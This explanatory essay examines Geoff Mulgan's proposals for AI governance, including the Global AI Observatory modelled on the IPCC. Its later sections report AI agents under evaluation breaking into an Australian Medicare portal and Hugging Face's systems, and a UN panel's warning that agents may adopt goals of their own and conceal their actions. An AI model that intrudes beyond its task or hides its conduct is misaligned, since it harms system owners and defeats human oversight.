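# Geoff Mulgan's proposals for governing AI and the Global AI Observatory

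## Who is Geoff Mulgan, and what does he mean by collective intelligence?

Geoff Mulgan (born 1961) is a British academic and former government strategist who has argued since 2016 that artificial intelligence needs new public institutions, both national and global. His best-known proposal is the Global AI Observatory, an international body that would gather and publish facts and analysis about AI. He and five co-authors set out the plan in 2023.

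Mulgan's proposals concern AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and working practices through which societies steer how people build and use AI. Much of the public argument about AI governance concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Mulgan is impatient with that argument, and contends in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that technology companies distract journalists and politicians from issues such as facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright by talking up the end of humanity.

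Mulgan's reasons for wanting new institutions go back to an older interest in collective intelligence, the capacity of groups of people, often with machines, to observe, remember, reason and decide together.

### Career and earlier books

Mulgan's first job was in city government. He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he got to know people building the internet, and he took a doctorate in telecommunications at the University of Westminster. In 1993 he co-founded Demos, a London think tank. From 1997 to 2004 he worked in Tony Blair's government, where he ran the Strategy Unit and headed policy at 10 Downing Street. He says he told Blair in 1998 to cancel Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faulty records were later used to convict hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters.

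After government he became the first chief executive of the Young Foundation, which the Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Professor Sir Geoff Mulgan* describes as a leading centre for social innovation. He ran Nesta, the UK's innovation foundation, from 2011 to 2019, and in 2020 moved to University College London as professor of collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation. He also co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab, which works on designing new public institutions. In the Carnegie Council's interview *Quand la science rencontre le pouvoir, avec Geoff Mulgan* (2024), he said that he was in many ways "a boring bureaucrat" who likes making systems and rules, and that people in politics and technology had failed to understand each other for thirty years.

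His books follow the same interests. *Communication and Control* (1991) covers the economics of communication networks. *Connexity* (1997) is about how people should live and govern themselves once networks link everyone's actions to everyone else's. *Another World Is Possible* (2022) is about how to revive social and political imagination.

Mulgan told the Carnegie Council that when he wrote a book about a connected world in the 1990s, he had "greatly underestimated many of the pathologies of the internet". He said that almost none of the internet's builders he knew had foreseen that platforms would encourage compulsive behaviour and amplify misinformation. His main book on collective intelligence, written two decades later, is more guarded. Its central claim is still hopeful, that any person, organisation or group could thrive better by drawing on the brainpower of other people and machines.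 But Mulgan warns that successful thought depends on structure and organisation as well as connections.

### The argument of *Big Mind*

That book is *Big Mind: How Collective Intelligence Can Change Our World*, which Princeton University Press published at the end of 2017 with a 2018 date. It starts from the puzzle that the world has more and better tools for thinking than ever before, yet, as Mulgan put it in his summary for Nesta, *Collective intelligence as humanity's biggest challenge*, it doesn't often feel all that clever. Investment banks full of able people and expensive machines lose billions, and intelligence agencies misjudge events. Mulgan also pointed out, in an article for Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, that most organisations run ordinary meetings in ways that contradict nearly everything researchers know about what makes meetings work.

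Mulgan begins by dividing intelligence into the distinct capacities a group needs to think well. Reading the Markets' *Mulgan, Big Mind* (2017) gives the fullest list of them: observation, focus, memory, creativity, empathy, coordination of movement, judgment, wisdom, and a model of the world that the group keeps up to date. Technology can strengthen each capacity, but each also takes time, money or attention. In the book, Mulgan therefore calls for a "cognitive economics", which, according to the Society of Professional Economists (2018), would study thought in terms of inputs, outputs and trade-offs.

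Capacities scattered among many people add up to little unless something joins them. Mulgan calls the things that join them infrastructures. The Centre for Public Impact quotes passages in which he names four: shared standards and rules, physical objects with intelligence built into them (a map would be a simple example), institutions that can pay for hard thinking, and looser networks of people.

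Even a group with all these capacities can think badly, so the book adds five organising principles, which MIT Sloan Management Review printed in an extract from the fifth chapter. The first is autonomy, which means that arguments must be able to develop without being distorted by rank, ego or ownership. Balance means having the capacities in the right proportions for the task, since a group can have plenty of data but poor judgment, or a good memory but few new ideas. Focus is knowing what to ignore. Reflexiveness is the habit of examining one's own thinking, for instance by writing down predictions and asking what went wrong when they fail. The last principle is integration for action, the ability to turn many kinds of evidence into one decision.

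Each principle conflicts with something in ordinary group life. Autonomy threatens the people in charge. Reflexiveness takes time, which is scarce when a group has to act quickly. Focus is difficult for curious people, as clever people tend to be. Mulgan concludes that collective intelligence is fragile and can go backwards, as it has in many past civilisations.

Mulgan's account of reflexiveness in the book also distinguishes three loops of learning, which city traffic can illustrate. In the first, the city keeps its existing picture of traffic, and engineers retime the lights as new vehicle counts arrive. An organisation that learns only in this way can become extremely efficient at the wrong task. In the second, the city changes its categories, perhaps because someone notices that counting vehicles hides the number of people in each one. In the third, it changes how it thinks by altering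 who takes part in traffic decisions and what counts as evidence.

Mulgan thinks, for several reasons, that more data and computing need not lead to better decisions. In his view, the most common failure is a loss of autonomy, when power, incentives or loyalty override what people in the organisation know. The reviewer for Civil Service World recognised this from experience of government, where information from the front line too often fails to reach the top of a department.

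He also blames the market that the tools were built for. According to his summary for Nesta, the military, finance, marketing and electoral politics account for most of the investment in large-scale intelligence. Detecting small differences quickly is valuable in those fields, so technology for sensing and matching advanced faster than technology for understanding. Mental health, the environment and community life offered larger gains to society but had much less influence on what engineers built.

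Mulgan thinks collective intelligence needs people to organise it, and he rejects the belief, common in the internet's early decades, that a networked world becomes intelligent on its own. Somebody has to check the data, agree on the labels and pay the staff, and in many fields nobody sees this as their role. He thinks this work is most neglected at the global level, where the potential rewards are also greatest, and the proposal for the Observatory grew from the same idea.

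### People and machines in one assembly

Mulgan calls a deliberately built combination of people and machines an "assembly". The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017) gives the example of a city that becomes collectively intelligent about air pollution. The published summary of the lecture does not list the assembly's parts, but the capacities in *Big Mind* suggest how they would divide the work.

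Sensors on lamp posts observe the pollution. A database serves as the memory, and a model uses it to predict which junctions will be most polluted on a still, cold day. Doctors and residents supply what the sensors miss, such as which children are wheezing and why their parents drive them to school anyway. Councillors judge whether closing a road is worth the harm to the shops along it. Once the road has closed, analysts compare the forecast with the readings and correct the model, or discover that the city has been measuring the wrong pollutant. If the councillors never see the forecast, or no one checks it afterwards, the other parts lose most of their value. This is why Mulgan describes assemblies as multiplicative rather than additive. In the 2017 lecture he said they were appearing only falteringly, in health and the environment, and that the world lacked the theory and skilled people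 to run them and a viable way to pay for them.

Like Mulgan, Thomas Malone, who founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, wants to study and improve the combination of people and machines. He asks how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. Nesta listed Malone's centre among those whose insights it meant to build on.

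In a review with the same title as Mulgan's book, *Big Mind. How Collective Intelligence Can Change Our World*, Watts refers readers who want a survey of the research to the handbook that Malone edited with Michael Bernstein in 2015. Mulgan instead offers his own theory and illustrates it with examples from many sources, including poetry and ancient wisdom. Watts suggests that a narrower focus might have allowed a stronger empirical case.

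One of Watts's sharper complaints is that Mulgan likes to show that an organisation can have too much of something, such as exploration of new ideas, and then that it can have too little. This implies that there is a right amount, but Mulgan gives no method for telling whether a given organisation is above or below it. The gap is serious because balance is one of the five principles, and without a way to measure it, almost any failure can be explained as an imbalance after the fact. Watts also doubts that a single theory can cover firms, small groups and whole societies. He points out that what is good for the collective's intelligence may conflict with what its members gain from belonging, a conflict that Mulgan sometimes obscures.

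His closing worry, that fake news and Twitter bots may already have made Mulgan's enthusiasm outdated, seems less fair. In the extract published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Mulgan counts liars, trolls and spammers among the enemies of collective intelligence. Still, *Big Mind* is best read as a framework for asking questions about institutions. It does not show that groups that follow the five principles make better decisions than others, and Mulgan calls for practical experiments to build up the field.

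### Trying it out at Nesta

In 2018 Nesta, the foundation Mulgan ran, set up a Centre for Collective Intelligence Design, with Peter Baeck as its director. Nesta's *Developing a new Centre For Collective Intelligence Design* proposed starting with a problem and only then choosing the technology. Its examples included how a city could manage its air quality better and how diabetes care could draw on what patients know as well as what doctors know. The centre also planned to make small grants for experiments that combined human and machine intelligence.

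Nesta already had some practical experience. Its overview of its AI work, from around the end of 2017, describes pilots in London and Essex that applied machine learning to past cases of housing violations and modern slavery to help predict new ones. Software can find patterns in more records than officials could read, but people still have to visit the address and judge whether someone there is being held against their will. The overview gives no figures on how accurate the predictions were, so the pilots illustrate what Mulgan had in mind but don't show that it worked. The overview also mentions Nesta's design for a Machine Intelligence Commission, a public body that would oversee such systems.

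The foundation was also interested in democracy. Mulgan had written that many parliaments and parties "look dumber than the societies they serve", and he co-wrote Nesta's report *Digital Democracy* (2017), which looked at how parliaments, city governments and parties were using online tools to involve citizens.

He had less patience with smart cities, the schemes to fit cities out with sensors and software. In *Intelligence as an outcome not an input*, an essay he wrote while still running Nesta, he placed them in a long line of projects, including smart homes and digital government, in which technologists started with a product and then looked for a use. These projects wasted money and provoked a public backlash, and he says he lived through several rounds of this. Doing well on a narrow measure can also cause harm elsewhere. His example is Facebook, which he says optimised for clicks and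 harmed democracy. His remedy is to start from the outcome people want and work backwards to the mixture of people and tools that might produce it.

Mulgan uses the car to explain how a technology becomes useful. Engines and bodies improved, but cars would still have been dangerous without speed limits, road markings, driving tests and changed attitudes to drink-driving. He expected AI to need similar rules and norms, and this is where his theory of intelligence begins to turn into an argument for governance. He also complained that investment in AI was many thousands of times greater than investment in collective intelligence, though he gave no source for the ratio, and proposed moving 1% of the AI money to collective intelligence.

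Parts of the Nesta essay are out of date. Mulgan wrote that AI offered very little for decisions that required nuanced judgment under uncertainty, and that it could do little to help people find new categories when the old ones failed. He was describing the machine learning of the late 2010s, and the systems of 2026 do much more of both. His case for combining people and machines therefore needs a better basis than a list of things machines can't do.

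### Intelligence and its purposes

In *AI, AGI and the future*, an essay excerpted online in March 2026, Mulgan reads the Latin roots of the word "intelligence" as meaning choosing between options. Choices make sense only in relation to a purpose and a setting, so on this view intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of. An autonomous vehicle, for example, uses several different tools to sense, navigate and decide, and often needs adjusting for a new environment. Mulgan expects the future of AI to look more like a forest, with its predators, diseases and occasional fires, than like one super-machine.

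He concludes from this that creatures want different things, and that no calculation can convert all their wants into a common unit the way money makes prices comparable. "Machines can be aligned," he writes. "Sentient beings cannot be." In AI research, aligning a system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

The first half of the remark is overstated, since developers cannot yet reliably align their most capable models. It is also hard to reconcile with a sentence shortly before it, in which Mulgan says that machines, like wasps, bears and humans, have "life-wishes" of their own. If machines do have such wishes, it is unclear why they would be easier to align than bears.

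The second half matters more for his proposals, and it doesn't depend on the first. If people's values have no common measure, then even if an AI is perfectly obedient, people must still decide whose purposes it should obey. Mulgan had already told the Carnegie Council that many issues people call ethical are really political, because they concern what a society decides together about risks, costs and benefits. On that view, engineers cannot settle the question through an AI's design, and the problem of AI includes the quality of the institutions that make these decisions.

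## Why does he think AI is badly governed, and does the evidence bear him out?

Mulgan argues that governments let AI into credit, policing and welfare without creating public bodies that could oversee it. He first asked for such a body in 2016, and most of his later arguments developed from what happened to that request.

### The commission that Britain didn't build

In *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, a paper based on a February 2016 talk at the Alan Turing Institute, Mulgan proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. Nesta said it would have "some formal powers of investigation and action". With such powers, it could ask a lender how its credit-scoring software worked, test the software on sample applicants and press for changes before other lenders copied it.

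Mulgan's favourite precedent is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which Parliament created after a long public debate about in vitro fertilisation and cloning. He told the Carnegie Council that this regulator decides which experiments are lawful and must explain its reasoning to the public. He said that science kept advancing under it and the public stayed confident. He contrasts this with GM crops and personal health data, where he thinks a lack of trust held back progress.

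From these cases he concluded that AI would need trusted institutions before people could enjoy its full benefits. This now looks partly wrong, because people evidently didn't wait for a trusted regulator before using AI. Mulgan often complains that it became part of daily life anyway. The case for a commission now rests more on preventing harm than on encouraging use.

In July 2018 Nesta announced that the government was putting Mulgan's proposal into effect through a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. This was an overstatement, because Mulgan's commission could have inspected a company's software, whereas the Centre could only ask to see it. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) made the Centre an advisory committee of the culture department, staffed by that department's civil servants. Its job was to look for gaps in regulation, identify good practice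 and advise ministers, and its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State. Some respondents to the consultation suggested a power to request information, but the terms of reference included no such power.

Ministers promised to give the Centre a basis in law after a trial phase, but never did. In February 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to the Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the government then moved its work to other teams in the science and technology department. Murray (2025), a minister there, told Parliament that the work on algorithmic transparency had gone to the Government Digital Service. Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that a new prime minister decided in 2026 to abolish the department.

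Mulgan, in *Designing new public institutions for the UK in the 2020s and beyond*, an essay from 2024, wrote that the Centre "never won political engagement". He suggested that institutions tend to survive when they have a moral mission, a reputation for competence and strong relationships with the public or with experts. He also described an "iron law of incumbent scepticism", by which people at the top of existing bodies are sure that any new task belongs to an existing body. (He adds that they are sometimes right.)

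Mulgan's Institutional Architecture Lab makes a broader version of this argument. He wrote in the 2024 essay that hundreds of centres study how to organise a business, but none specialises in designing public institutions. In Philea's *The trouble with our institutions* (2026), Mulgan and his co-founder Juha Leppänen say that very little work went into designing institutions for AI, which left powerful companies facing weak public bodies or none. They want charitable foundations to help fill the gap.

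The gap is real, but the Centre's history suggests that design was not the main obstacle. Officials had already planned a stronger, statutory body, but no minister wanted to spend parliamentary time on it.

### Regulation by trial

A commission with real powers would still have had to deal with products that change every few months. Mulgan's answer, introduced in the Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017), is to develop regulation alongside a new technology, through trials, supervised testing and early public debate, before fixing the rules. The older doctrine was that rules should be constant, simple and predictable. Mulgan would have regulators issue temporary, conditional licences, collect data on the results and reconsider after a year.

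Nesta's *How does anticipatory regulation work?* gives the example of Singapore's Energy Market Authority, which runs a "sandbox", a scheme for trying out new products under supervision. The authority measures a product's effects there before deciding how to regulate it, and may change the permanent rules based on the results. This only works if the trial stays within its limits, which AI developers had trouble ensuring in 2026.

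### The thousand-cell matrix

Mulgan thinks most proposals for regulating AI are too simple. In a 2023 article for the magazine Noema, Mulgan and Siddarth set out three lists, and asked readers to imagine them as the axes of a cube. (Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, and worked on the Observatory plan.)

| Harm | Field of use | Response |
|---|---|---|
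| Misinformation | Media | Legal liability |
| Bias | Politics | Transparency and explanation |
| Disruption | Health | Standards and safety rules |
| Disaster | War | Bans |
| Impoverishment | Finance | Sandboxes and anticipatory regulation |
| Monopoly | Trade | Licensing, for example of foundation models |
| Abuse | Education | Voluntary codes and norms |
| Distrust | Policing | Data and public education |

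Any harm can combine with any field and any response, so the rows have no meaning, and the cube has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 cells, though Mulgan calls it the thousand-cell matrix. Many cells would stay empty. For example, it is hard to see what purpose a voluntary code on monopoly in warfare would serve.

One cell that needs filling is the use of transparency rules against bias in policing. Suppose a police force buys software that ranks neighbourhoods by predicted crime. If the software learned from past arrests, it may keep sending officers to the places they already patrol most. A transparency rule would make the force publish what the tool does, what data it learned from and how officers use its rankings, so outsiders could check for bias. The UK has a transparency standard for public sector algorithms, which the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit called one of the first such initiatives in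 the world. In finance, the same harm might need a different response. A borrower turned down by a biased system may gain little from a published description of it, and more from a right to sue.

Mulgan supports the matrix with analogies to cars and finance. In a late 2023 essay for Global Brief, *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, he returns to the hundreds of separate rules that govern cars. Different bodies license vehicles, build roads and test drivers. He adds that governments also write separate rules for pensions, insurance, mortgages and other parts of finance, rather than regulating it through generic principles. He says scientists who expect generic licensing or safety rules to be enough for AI are "quite wrong".

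Both analogies are incomplete, because governments also regulate cars and banks at the source. A carmaker that fits faulty airbags has to recall the cars, wherever they are driven. Banks have to hold capital against losses on many kinds of lending.

Rules at the source matter even more for AI, because one general model can mark essays, screen job applicants and write a hospital's software. A flaw in that model affects all of those uses at once, and the regulators of schools, employers and hospitals would each have to find it separately. Testing the model before release would be cheaper and safer. This is the best argument against governing AI mainly by sector.

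Mulgan recognises this, since his own list of responses includes licensing foundation models (the large general models on which companies build many products). But a licence for a general model would cover every harm in every field, which is 64 cells of the matrix, and it has the same standing there as a voluntary code. The matrix is a useful checklist of what governments might forget, but it can't show a government with a small staff where to start.

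### Why politics has to do the job, and does it badly

Mulgan thinks politicians have to decide which cells matter most. His book *When Science Meets Power* (Polity Press, winter 2023–24) is about what he calls the science-politics paradox. Politics is the only collective means of steering science, because only governments can pass laws, ban things and move public money. But he told the Carnegie Council that politics in its present form is "woefully ill-suited" to doing so.

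His clearest example is the Covid pandemic, when British ministers said they would follow the science. Scientists could tell them that infections might grow exponentially, but no epidemiological model could settle how to weigh the young against the old, or health against civil liberties. The scientists found themselves close to making executive decisions without the training or clear accountability to do so, and many who knew a lot about biomedicine knew very little about mental health.

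Mulgan sees the same confusion in AI. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Americans apparently backed the idea by about five to one, but the letter contained no plan for carrying it out, and no pause followed. He contrasts this with the Montreal agreements on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where scientists and politicians each understood their role.

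This is also why he is impatient with AI ethics. He takes from Aristotle the idea that ethics mainly concerns the individual and politics the community. Whether the police may scan faces in a shopping street is political in this sense, because residents disagree and one rule will bind them all. Calling it ethical makes it sound like a question an expert panel could settle. Mulgan told the Carnegie Council that ethics "risks being a spray-on aerosol", and said he would like bodies with "ethics" in their titles to add the word "politics".

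Mulgan's remedy for weak politics is to train politicians. He points out that a person can become prime minister without an hour of preparation, while civil servants have whole colleges to train them. China's ministers and governors attend residential courses every year, the Bloomberg foundation runs a programme for American mayors, and Australia has the McKinnon Institute. Mulgan wants every country to have at least one such academy.

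Training politicians is a sensible and fairly cheap idea, though he offers no evidence that it leads to better regulation of technology. He also assumes the problem is mostly ignorance. A minister who understands AI well may still decline to regulate it because a large company has promised to build a data centre in a marginal constituency.

### The seven moves

By August 2026 Mulgan was putting much more weight on that second explanation. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, a longer version of his essay on the "distraction machine", starts from a contradiction. To raise money, AI companies have to say that their technology will transform the world. But if it will, the public has every reason to want more than private companies in charge of it. He says the industry escapes the contradiction with seven moves:

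- **Distract:** fund ethics centres and research on model safety as an alternative to legislation.
- **Amplify:** issue vague warnings about existential risk.
- **Mystify:** describe AI as something close to magic.
- **Feint:** call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
- **Co-opt:** get friendly people into key places in government.
- **Threaten:** warn that investment will go elsewhere.
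- **Block:** stop the creation of any institution strong enough to push back.

Mulgan's main example of distraction is the AI safety summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit launched the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models. Mulgan calls this work important but says it addresses a tiny fraction of the thousand cells and has had little real-world impact. At the time of the summit, he complained that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, talked as if safety were the only issue that mattered.

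Mulgan wrote in Global Brief that there is "no doubt that the longer-term risks are important", but objected that people had too often talked them up as a deliberate strategy to divert governments from acting now. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme hopes and fears crowd out questions of responsibility. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry itself imposed the extinction story.

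Some of Mulgan's evidence is about the scale of AI lobbying. He says that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, and that the industry's federal lobbying budget passed $40 million in the first half of 2026. He gives no source for these figures. If they are right, they show that the industry has the means to block regulation, but not what the lobbyists asked for.

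Better evidence came five weeks after his essay, on 29 September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In a hostile but detailed commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that the commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor. The auditor's reports go to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg explained is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone.

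According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into an Australian health portal, and told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. This fits well with Mulgan's claim that companies prefer arrangements without a public backstop.

### Did talk of extinction do the damage?

His claim that warnings of extinction diverted governments from present harms is harder to defend, because it is a claim about cause. If it were true, we would expect to see rules to prevent extinction and few rules on anything else. The UK has hardly any rules to prevent extinction. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) quotes a lawyer as saying that English law contains "nothing framed specifically at frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would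 not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Breese describes legislators as caught between future catastrophe and present harm, which partly supports Mulgan. But the government has legislated for neither, so it seems reluctant to regulate AI at all.

The European Union is also a counterexample. Its negotiators agreed the AI Act, which covers facial recognition and many other present-day uses, in December 2023, a month after Bletchley and at the height of the public argument about extinction. Mulgan counts the EU and China as places where the seven moves failed, but he doesn't explain why the same warnings distracted them so little. When Germany and France resisted EU rules on large language models that autumn, he said governments were desperate to keep the support of big firms, which is an economic motive unrelated to fear of extinction.

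In the United States, too, enthusiasm for AI seems to have influenced policy more than fear has. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so is hardly neutral, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, not the risks, were driving many political decisions. The White House's actions supported his claim. On the day of the company pact, President Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Görgen notes that the order did not mention risk.

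Fear of AI can even help the case for regulation. In 2018 Nesta, which Mulgan then ran, publicised a YouGov poll in which 41% of respondents rated AI at least as great a threat to mankind as nuclear weapons. Nesta used the poll to argue for public engagement and global governance.

In 2023 Mulgan called these risks "fairly distant", a description that is also out of date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, published a brief on the loss of human control over AI. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings.

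The panel said people could lose control of an AI system if its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing around it stops it. It found all three conditions in a real system. It said the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. But it warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

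The UN General Assembly appointed the panel that reported these findings, so they are hard to attribute to an industry playbook. They also make Mulgan's distinction between present and distant harms less clear, since a break-in at a real company is a present harm. Finally, they show a weakness in anticipatory regulation, because the agents escaped during a test.

Mulgan could fairly reply that a panel which reports such behaviour still needs another body with the power to act on it.

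Amodei's later proposals are the hardest to explain as a "feint". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Mulgan had written that tech leaders float radical ideas "while never conceding an inch in relation to real regulation", but letting the government stop a company from training its next model would be a substantial concession, at least on paper.

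Mulgan could call this a feint too, but if he treats every call for regulation that way, no evidence could count against him. A fairer test would be what Anthropic's lobbyists do once there is a detailed bill.

Mulgan's claim that the EU still has "only one institution to regulate AI", Spain's AI supervision agency, is wrong as worded. The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office it set up in 2024. The Act scheduled the power to fine the makers of those models to begin in August 2026, the month Mulgan's essay appeared. It also requires each member state to name authorities to enforce the rest of the law.

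He would have been more accurate if he had said that Spain was unusual in creating a new agency for the purpose. Italy, for example, gave the work to its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies. Mulgan may not count the AI Office because it is part of the Commission and not independent, which is a fair concern. But the office directly supervises general models, whatever people use them for, and his matrix handles that part of the job worst.

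## What would a Global AI Observatory do?

The Observatory would find out what is happening in AI and tell governments, which would then decide what to do about it. Mulgan's five co-authors were Thomas Malone, Divya Siddarth, her colleague Saffron Huang, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Joshua Tan, who directed the Metagovernance Project, a research group.

Mulgan and his colleagues published three versions of the proposal in 2023. The Carnegie Council published the fullest, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023), in July. Mulgan and Siddarth listed the same six functions in their Noema article and thanked the other four authors. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter text by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues for MIT's business school, cuts the list to four. It leaves out the shared data on spending and uses,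 the model laws, and any rules on access to AI models.

All three versions rest on the premise that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. AI is founded on data, yet outsiders know very little about the field, partly because companies keep much of the most important work secret. The Carnegie Council version therefore calls the Observatory "a necessary condition for more serious regulation".

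"Necessary" is too strong, because governments often learn about an industry by regulating it. Mulgan and Siddarth mention that the EU's planned law would require developers to identify the copyrighted material in their training data. The EU agreed on that law five months later without an Observatory. The premise fits smaller countries better, since few of them could make a foreign AI company disclose anything.

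### The climate panel as a model

The proposed observatory is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up in 1988. The IPCC has 195 member countries. It describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, meaning that it discusses possible responses to climate change without telling governments which to choose (IPCC, 2024). The panel assesses other people's research but does none itself, so it runs no climate models and takes no measurements (IPCC, 2021).

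According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, member governments must first agree on a report's outline, schedule and budget. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau then nominate experts. The Bureau, a group of senior scientists whom the governments elect, picks the authors from the nominees and tries to balance disciplines, regions and gender. The authors, who are volunteers, assess the published literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.

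Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The IPCC says the scientists attend to make sure that any changes match the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, rather than negotiating it line by line.

This process is slow, with five to seven years between the main reports, according to the United Nations University. The current cycle began in July 2023, but the panel did not choose its authors until August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four possible schedules, under which the last of the three main reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029.

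Governments haven't agreed on a schedule. They disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028, and have failed to settle it at six meetings in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In early December 2026 they agreed a budget for the following year, just before the money ran out, but postponed the decision on the schedule until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

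The Observatory would copy much of this. Member organisations would nominate the experts, scientists would do most of the work, and governments would still make the decisions. But the authors want it to assess new developments much faster. They also want to use collective intelligence methods to gather observations from thousands of scientists and citizens, who might notice a new AI capability before it appears in any journal. And they suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does.

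Unlike the IPCC, which reviews published studies, the Observatory would have to collect much of its own evidence, some of it from companies with good reasons to withhold it. The proposal barely discusses this difference.

The Observatory would also lose some authority by working quickly. Much of the IPCC's strength comes from having governments argue over every line of a summary, which makes it awkward for them to disown it later. An AI body couldn't wait for that. A report started in July 2023 on the IPCC's timetable would still have been in draft in 2026, when AI agents were breaking into websites. The proposal doesn't specify whether governments would approve the Observatory's findings. As a compromise, the scientists could publish quick assessments in their own name and ask governments to approve only the annual report.

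### The six functions

The Observatory's first task would be to build a worldwide database of AI incidents in a standard format. Mulgan and colleagues give the example of AI helping someone create a dangerous pathogen. Mulgan and Siddarth add a more ordinary case, the trouble over an algorithm that Rotterdam used in its welfare system. Each record would cover the system's purpose and uses, how its developers trained and tested it, and what happened as a result.

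The proposal doesn't specify who would file the reports, but they are meant to help governments coordinate across borders and make them less likely to misread each other. For example, if an AI agent from a Chinese company disrupted an American power grid, a shared record of similar accidents would help officials in Washington judge whether it was an attack.

The observatory would also keep a registry of the most important AI systems so that governments could follow their effects. It would select systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spend interacting with them, and how much is at stake. The proposal gives no weights for these measures, which can rank systems differently. If 10 million people each use a chatbot for two hours a week, that is 20 million person-hours. A city's fraud-detection software might score 30,000 welfare claimants who never use it themselves, which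 is zero person-hours, though a wrong score could leave a family without income. Whether the second system gets into the registry would depend on how much weight the staff give to the stakes.

In the two longer versions, the Observatory would "ideally" also set rules for giving outsiders access to examine the models. Mulgan and colleagues note that Singapore already had a registry and that the UK was considering one.

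The Observatory's third function would be to gather basic facts about AI, such as how much money goes into it, where, in which fields and for what uses. Governments, companies and international bodies already hold many of these figures, but not in one accessible place, and investment is especially hard to trace. A finance ministry could use the results to see, for example, whether its country was paying for AI research that others had already funded.

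Fourth, working groups would study AI's effects on jobs, education, the media and health care. They would gather and interpret data and make forecasts, such as which skills language models might make less valuable. The proposal calls for measures of benefit as well as harm, from the economic value of AI products to the effects of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarisation. This part is closest to the IPCC, since much of the evidence would come from published research. The groups also fit Mulgan's thousand-cell matrix, because each would look at one field of use.

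The fifth function is to offer governments options for regulation, possibly including model laws that each country could adapt. The proposal cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, as one source of lessons. This could be the observatory's most useful service for a country whose justice ministry has no staff who understand AI.

Finally, an annual report would set out the state of AI and the choices governments face. It could build on Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. It would also include predictions and scenarios for technologies likely to come into use within two to three years. That horizon is ambitious, because a first edition in the summer of 2023 would have needed to include predictions about the AI agents of June 2026.

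### How the database would handle the Medicare breach

The case of one of those agents shows what an incident record might look like. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending in Australia. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance.

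| Entry | What the record would hold |
|---|---|
| System | An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models |
| Task | Research on medical spending |
| Setting | Training and evaluation inside the company |
| Event | The agent made the portal's server carry out instructions without a password, and retrieved non-public data |
| Harm | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information |
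| Training and testing | Details for OpenAI to supply |
| Breach | 19 June |
| Discovery | By 12 August |
| First notice to the government | 10 September |

The setting comes from OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which the company apologised. A good record would also link to related events. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) summarises reporting that the agent reached three other systems that month.

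The list of contents doesn't mention dates, which are the most revealing details in this case. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Its email then sat in a public inbox for a day and a half before staff saw it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

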